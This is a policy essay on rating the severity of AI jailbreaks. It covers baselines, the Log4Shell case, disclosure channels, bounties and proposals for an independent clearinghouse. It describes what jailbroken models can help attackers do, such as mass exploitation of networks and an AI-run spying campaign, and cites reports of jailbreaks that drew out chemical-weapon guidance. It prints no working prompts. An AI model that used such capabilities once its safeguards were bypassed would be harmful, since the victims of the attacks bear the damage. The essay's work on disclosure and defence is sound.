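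OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors the company's internal safety group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Other developers build the comparison into their definition of a dangerous model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects these definitions. Amazon's critical level for cyberattacks requires material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a new model could fall below it because somebody else had published an equally capable one. Google's definition refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's definition, in the version examined there, covers any model that can significantly enhance or automate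 sophisticated destructive attacks, and does not mention what is available elsewhere.

### A tool that is new only to beginners

What attackers can already do depends on the attacker. A professional may have been able to break into a certain kind of server for ten years, while a beginner still can't. One criterion in Anthropic's draft is whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices", so a jailbreak that brings beginners up to an ordinary professional standard may get few points.

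Beginners could matter more than experts because there are many more of them. Suppose 1,000 experts each carry out ten attacks a year. A jailbreak that makes them 20% more productive adds 2,000 attacks. Another jailbreak doesn't help experts but enables 5% of 100,000 beginners to carry out one attack each, which adds 5,000. These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000.

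Several companies therefore define their thresholds around less skilled attackers. Microsoft's threshold refers to a "low- to medium-skilled actor", and Amazon's to someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. OpenAI's high threshold for biological weapons covers help to "novice" actors with basic technical training.

There is a good case for Anthropic's emphasis on experts, though. Helping a beginner with one step of an attack may achieve little if they get stuck on the next. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that language models can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count fell suddenly when a provider of free domain names shut down. This suggests writing the emails was not the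 main obstacle. Experts can also cause more damage per attack. And a scale that gave high marks for teaching beginners the basics would rate many hacking tutorials as dangerous.

The draft also partly accounts for beginners, because a jailbreak can earn the top score for capability gain if it produces expert-level output, whoever receives it. Competent but unremarkable output is harder to score. In those cases, an assessor could score the capability gain twice, once for a beginner and once for an expert, and use the higher result.

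Advances by experts can also spread to beginners. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations, and treats the links between the groups as more important than any one group. A professional team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can download. Someone who finds a difficult jailbreak could similarly package it as a simple tool.

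### When the Log4Shell zero holds

Anthropic gives its zero to a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to identify Log4Shell. The case for extending that zero to other tasks varies:

| What the jailbroken model does today | What attackers already have | Is zero justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw in Log4j's code | Public descriptions | Yes |
| Writes a basic exploit | Public exploits | Yes |
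| Sends that exploit to every reachable address | Automated scans that have run for years | Yes, or very nearly |
| Finds vulnerable copies deep inside custom software | Scanners with gaps, and other AI models | Only if those models do it as well |
| Breaks into many networks at once and searches each for valuable data | Human criminals, and recently open-weight models | It depends on the date and the cost |

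Attackers did not need AI for mass exploitation. Vulnerable copies of Log4j are still in use, but a jailbroken model that only repeated the existing automated scans would add almost nothing.

The work after the first break-in is harder to automate. Suppose a scan finds 5,000 company networks with an exploitable copy of Log4j. A gang of ten people needs two days of one person's time to search each network for something worth stealing, so it can search 150 networks in 30 days. A jailbroken model that can run thousands of attacks in parallel tries all 5,000 and succeeds in 2,500. That is 2,350 more victims than the gang could reach, even though the flaw has been public for years and a free scanner found every target.

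AI agents already do some of this work. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's investigation of a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list the ability to attack many victims at once among the main reasons attackers adopt a new tool. If a jailbreak unlocks attacks of this kind, the age of the flaw does not justify a score of zero.

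A zero could be justified later for a different reason: once attackers can download a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, jailbreaking Fable 5 gains them very little. In tests, each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so 2,500 attacks would cost about $105,000, although real companies may be harder to attack than a test network. The 2,500 victims would still be just as exposed, and they may even be in more danger because attackers would no longer need a jailbreak.

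Anthropic's safeguards already distinguish finding targets from attacking them. They classify scanning publicly accessible systems as low-risk, and breaking in and moving through a network as high-risk. The company prohibits all work on self-spreading malware. Its severity scale is less clear about attacks in bulk. Breadth depends partly on how many distinct targets a technique works on, but a jailbreak used to attack a million servers through Log4Shell alone would apparently get no points for breadth, because it uses only one vulnerability.

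### A baseline that stays put

Developers can counter drift by fixing the baseline at a date, as OpenAI does for biological weapons. Its high threshold compares the help a model gives with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021", so later chatbots are not part of the baseline. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with its researchers' 2024 baseline. Its cybersecurity threshold has no date and refers to "existing bottlenecks", which will change as tools improve.

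A fixed baseline would have caught the problem in the five-release example. By the second release, damage is 21% above the original $100 million, which exceeds the 15% limit. Developers also can't use a rival's new model as a circular excuse, because the fixed baseline excludes it.

A fixed baseline date works badly for individual jailbreaks. With a baseline from November 2021, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell would keep its top score for capability gain forever, so a developer would have to treat it as urgently as one that finds a new flaw of the same kind. An assessor could avoid this by freezing only the list of AI models in the baseline and keeping its public information and ordinary security tools up to date. The Log4Shell jailbreak would then score zero, since anyone can look up the flaw. But a jailbreak that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep a high score, even if fixing it no longer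 made a difference to attackers.

### A limit on the sum

Developers could instead keep the current baseline and add a limit on cumulative change. If the limit were 25% above the starting point, the first two releases in the example would pass and the third, at 33%, would fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the milder step of periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. Raman and colleagues would also have small gains trigger more testing, and would set the limit at a "substantial" increase to leave a margin before severe harm.

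A firm limit shared by several companies creates a fairness problem. The first two developers would use up most of the allowance, and the third would have to hold back a model that added no more danger than theirs. Companies that expected this would have a reason to release early, possibly before they finished testing.

### Two scores side by side

Reporting an absolute score beside the marginal one avoids much of this problem. Wallace and colleagues did something similar for gpt-oss. They compared it with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its high-risk threshold, so the comparison also related gpt-oss to an absolute limit. In the five-release example, an absolute limit of $140 million would stop the fourth release, however little it added to the third.

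Absolute scores are harder to estimate and can stay low for a long time before they become useful, but a change in them is informative. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its risk level for two of the four threat models in that report, though neither went above "low". A purely marginal score could have stayed flat or fallen over the same period if rivals' models had improved as quickly as Anthropic's.

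A jailbreak's absolute score could measure what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model, without subtracting what other tools offer. A jailbreak that only finds Log4Shell would get low absolute and marginal scores today, if the absolute score gives no credit for repeating public information. One that enables attacks on thousands of unpatched networks would get a high absolute score, even if its marginal score had fallen to zero because an open-weight model could do the same. The developer could reasonably fix another jailbreak first, but governments and the owners of those networks would still see from the absolute score that the danger had grown.

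## When should a jailbreak be scored again, and who should decide?

Assessors should score a jailbreak again whenever something happens that could change one of its axis scores. The developer can do the first scoring, but someone else should be able to check it, because a developer that chooses both the date and the baseline can often find a combination that gives a low score.

### What to record with a score

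Neither Anthropic nor CNAS lists everything an assessor should record, but the Log4Shell cases suggest what a useful entry would contain. This one uses the invented scores for the confidential technique:

- **Dates:** report received 1 December 2021, scored again 10 December
- **Task:** find the flaw in Log4j's source code
- **Baseline:** public exploits, public write-ups and scanners
- **Scores on 1 December:** capability gain 4, breadth 0, ease of weaponization 3, discoverability 0
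- **Scores on 10 December:** capability gain 0, so CJS-0
- **Reason for the change:** somebody published a working exploit on 9 December

The four separate scores matter because the total doesn't show how a jailbreak's severity will change with events. Suppose two jailbreaks both total 8. One has 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability, so a leak would raise its total to 12. The other has 1, 2, 1 and 4 for the same categories. It is already public, so a leak can't raise its total, but a slightly better free model would lower it to CJS-0.

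The entry should also give the reason for a change in score, so that readers can tell whether the assessor corrected an earlier score, as Apache did for the second Log4j flaw, or circumstances have changed. Because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, the assessor has to record the date and those tools.

### Events that call for a new score

| Event | Likely effect on the CJS score |
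|---|---|
| Somebody publishes the technique | Discoverability rises to the maximum |
| What the jailbreak produces becomes public | Capability gain falls, perhaps to zero |
| The developer deploys a fix | Ease of weaponization falls if the technique now needs many retries |
| Somebody gets around the fix | Ease of weaponization rises again |
| A comparable open-weight model comes out | Capability gain falls |
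| The developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards | Capability gain may rise |
| Attackers use the jailbreak | No axis covers this, but an assessor may raise the level |

The last row shows a gap in the draft, because none of the four axes measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak. Yet when Anthropic gave an example of the most severe class in June, it described a jailbreak that attackers are actively using to devastate power grids or banks. Evidence of use should also make an assessor doubt a capability gain of zero, since attackers seldom bother with a jailbreak if they can easily get the same help elsewhere.

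A new open-weight model should be tested before anyone lowers a score because of it. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, but the UK AI Security Institute's results didn't come out until 8 December, so an assessor who lowered a score in between would have been guessing.

Some changes in severity happen without an obvious event, as when free models become able to do easier tasks one at a time. These models trail closed models by only a few months, so a review every three months would catch most of these changes with little effort, provided the assessor has kept the original test.

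### Publishing and waiting can both pay

The discoverability axis is sensible for deciding what to fix first. But a researcher who thinks a developer has underrated a finding can raise its score by posting the technique online, which exposes everyone attackers could then target.

If a bounty paid $1,000 a point, publishing the Log4Shell technique while the flaw was still secret would raise the payment from $7,000 to $11,000. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay, so researchers can't make money from it this way. They may still have a reason to publish if they want a faster fix, because Anthropic plans to match its response to the severity level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some dissatisfied researchers will publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick repair. Rich Barton-Cooper has found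 universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI.

A developer may get a lower severity score by waiting, without breaking any rules. If it receives the Log4Shell report on 1 December and scores it the next day, the total is 7. If it scores the report on 10 December, the result is CJS-0. For a full jailbreak of Fable 5, the wait would have been about five months, and it is not unusual for a company to dispute a bug report for that long.

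### Which date should count

A bounty should depend on a jailbreak's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization on the day the report arrived, but not on its discoverability. Researchers then couldn't raise the payment by publishing, and wouldn't lose money if the assessment was slow. A researcher might still hold back a technique until the developer releases a more capable model, when the same technique would score higher. A further payment if the technique still works on the next model would remove most of the reason to wait.

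A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs the jailbreak's current score. The export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If they had lasted until December, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model by then, and the controls would have protected few people from a jailbreak of Fable 5. Any restriction based on a jailbreak should therefore include a date for scoring the jailbreak again. But if officials later ask whether the developer acted responsibly, they should use the score from when the developer knew about the jailbreak.

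Public statistics should also include the old scores. If a developer reported only current scores, most of its past jailbreaks would eventually be listed as CJS-0, and a year with severe jailbreaks would later look harmless.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but these require a non-disclosure agreement.

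| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bug bounty | OpenAI must accept the researcher; the NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic, CBRN | Bug bounty | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who needs its consent to discuss even a fixed jailbreak |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | HackerOne programme | Open to anyone, unpaid, no NDA; researchers may publish once they agree on timing, and may tell other affected developers |
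| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No place to describe the technique and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Outside its bounty programme |
| Meta | None identified | Jailbreaks fall outside its disclosure programme |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A report this serious clearly deserved an answer, though this is one person's experience with one company.

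Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, because a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, though they don't show that it explains any particular case. Google, however, says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier supports them on this point, because it was ready less than three weeks after the government acted on the Amazon report.

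The NDAs also make accurate scoring harder. An NDA with one company may leave it unclear whether a researcher can tell a second company that the same technique works on its model. If the second company isn't told, it can't fix the problem or count it in a baseline. Outsiders can't check the first company's score either. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, but Gleave says the developers still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes.

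### A rubric now and a clearinghouse later

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- limit NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to notify governments and other affected developers
- publish the rubric for a high-severity jailbreak, with an appeal to an independent expert
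- accept reports all year, on both CBRN and cyber misuse
- share jailbreak data and fixes with one another regularly

The appeal is the most useful of these for a score whose baseline changes over time. If a developer wanted to overrule the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the published totals would include the case. A developer could still decide that a capability gain was zero, but doing so repeatedly against expert advice would become embarrassing.

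For the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by one standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, researchers could publish their findings and collect a bounty jointly funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

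A clearinghouse could also record when each report arrives, so that a developer couldn't gain by delaying. But one organisation would then hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would give criminals and foreign intelligence services good reason to break into it. Gleave's organisation is also paid to test models, and might get more work under such a system. Neither objection seems strong enough to make the current arrangement preferable.

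### The CNAS plan for the US government

CNAS published its proposals on 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for new jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate the attack's severity, inform the rest of the government and authorise any public disclosure.

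Officials would rate a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Universality:** does it work for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields?
- **Depth:** does it work for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or extended work by an AI agent?
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous is the result, from help that is already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach?
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it?

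CNAS's depth axis, which separates a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that could be used to carry out a whole break-in, has no direct counterpart on Anthropic's scale. Its diffusion axis is more finely graded than Anthropic's discoverability axis because it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt that anyone can paste. Each kind of publication would be a separate reason to score the jailbreak again. But CNAS has no axis for how much skill or how many attempts the attack takes.

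Testing across the industry would give officials their own evidence about the baseline, which they lacked in the dispute over Fable 5. CNAS does not say when officials should repeat the assessment, although the monthly meetings would be an obvious time to do it.

The response would depend on severity. A developer might patch the jailbreak, rework its safeguards, limit access to people with verified identities or withdraw the model from the public. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, which remains useful even after a free model has lowered the jailbreak's score.

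The plan gives officials more control over disclosure than Barton-Cooper and Gleave would. Under a fixed embargo, a researcher knows when they can publish, but an official can keep postponing approval. The NSA also hacks foreign systems to gather intelligence, so it may have its own uses for an unfixed jailbreak.

### Who should keep the scale

Developers know their models best and have moved fastest, but they also have the most to gain from low scores. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will face the same doubts as a software vendor's private scoring system. It favors moving the work into an existing effort at OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, and describes OWASP's AIVSS as the most natural fit. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding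 members, so developers would still have a say.

Software security offers a precedent for having one organization set the scoring rules and another apply them. FIRST maintains CVSS, but Apache scored its own Log4j flaws, and outside researchers could check the scores by examining the code. They can't do that with a confidential jailbreak, so putting a neutral body in charge of the formula would not be enough. Somebody outside the company would also need access to the technique.

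The argument for a government scale is based on a comparison with other dangerous technologies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities. The agencies would publish the levels within six months and test them against real incidents, and independent examiners would check the safeguards. These levels would apply to models, so officials would still need a way to rate a single jailbreak.

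A government can see classified evidence about attackers and can compel a company to cooperate. But it can also keep its methods secret, which prevents researchers from challenging the baseline it uses. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it publicly.

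The best arrangement is probably for a standards body to keep the formula and an independent clearinghouse to check the scores. Government testers such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which already measure open-weight models, could publish a dated list of what attackers can do without a jailbreak. The formula could then stay the same for years while the list changed every month or two. Each government would still decide what to do about a critical score.

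### What has changed since June

Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a 2 June executive order set up. That order came before the CNAS paper, and the clearinghouse is not a standing process for jailbreaks.

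In July, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it a concrete first step towards a clearinghouse, but it depends on developers choosing to respond. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard includes only defences that some developers already use.

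Developers were already sharing some information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement that lets members exchange details of jailbreaks, and the Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have successfully shared information under it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement.

Outside checks on developers remain weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

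A single scale is still some way off. Ferreira reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one. Anthropic's draft, the CNAS axes, 0DIN's framework and AIVSS already existed. Resilient Cyber had warned in July that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every developer and regulator. Anthropic and Google belong to the Forum and both worked on Anthropic's draft, so at least the Forum's scale and that draft could merge.
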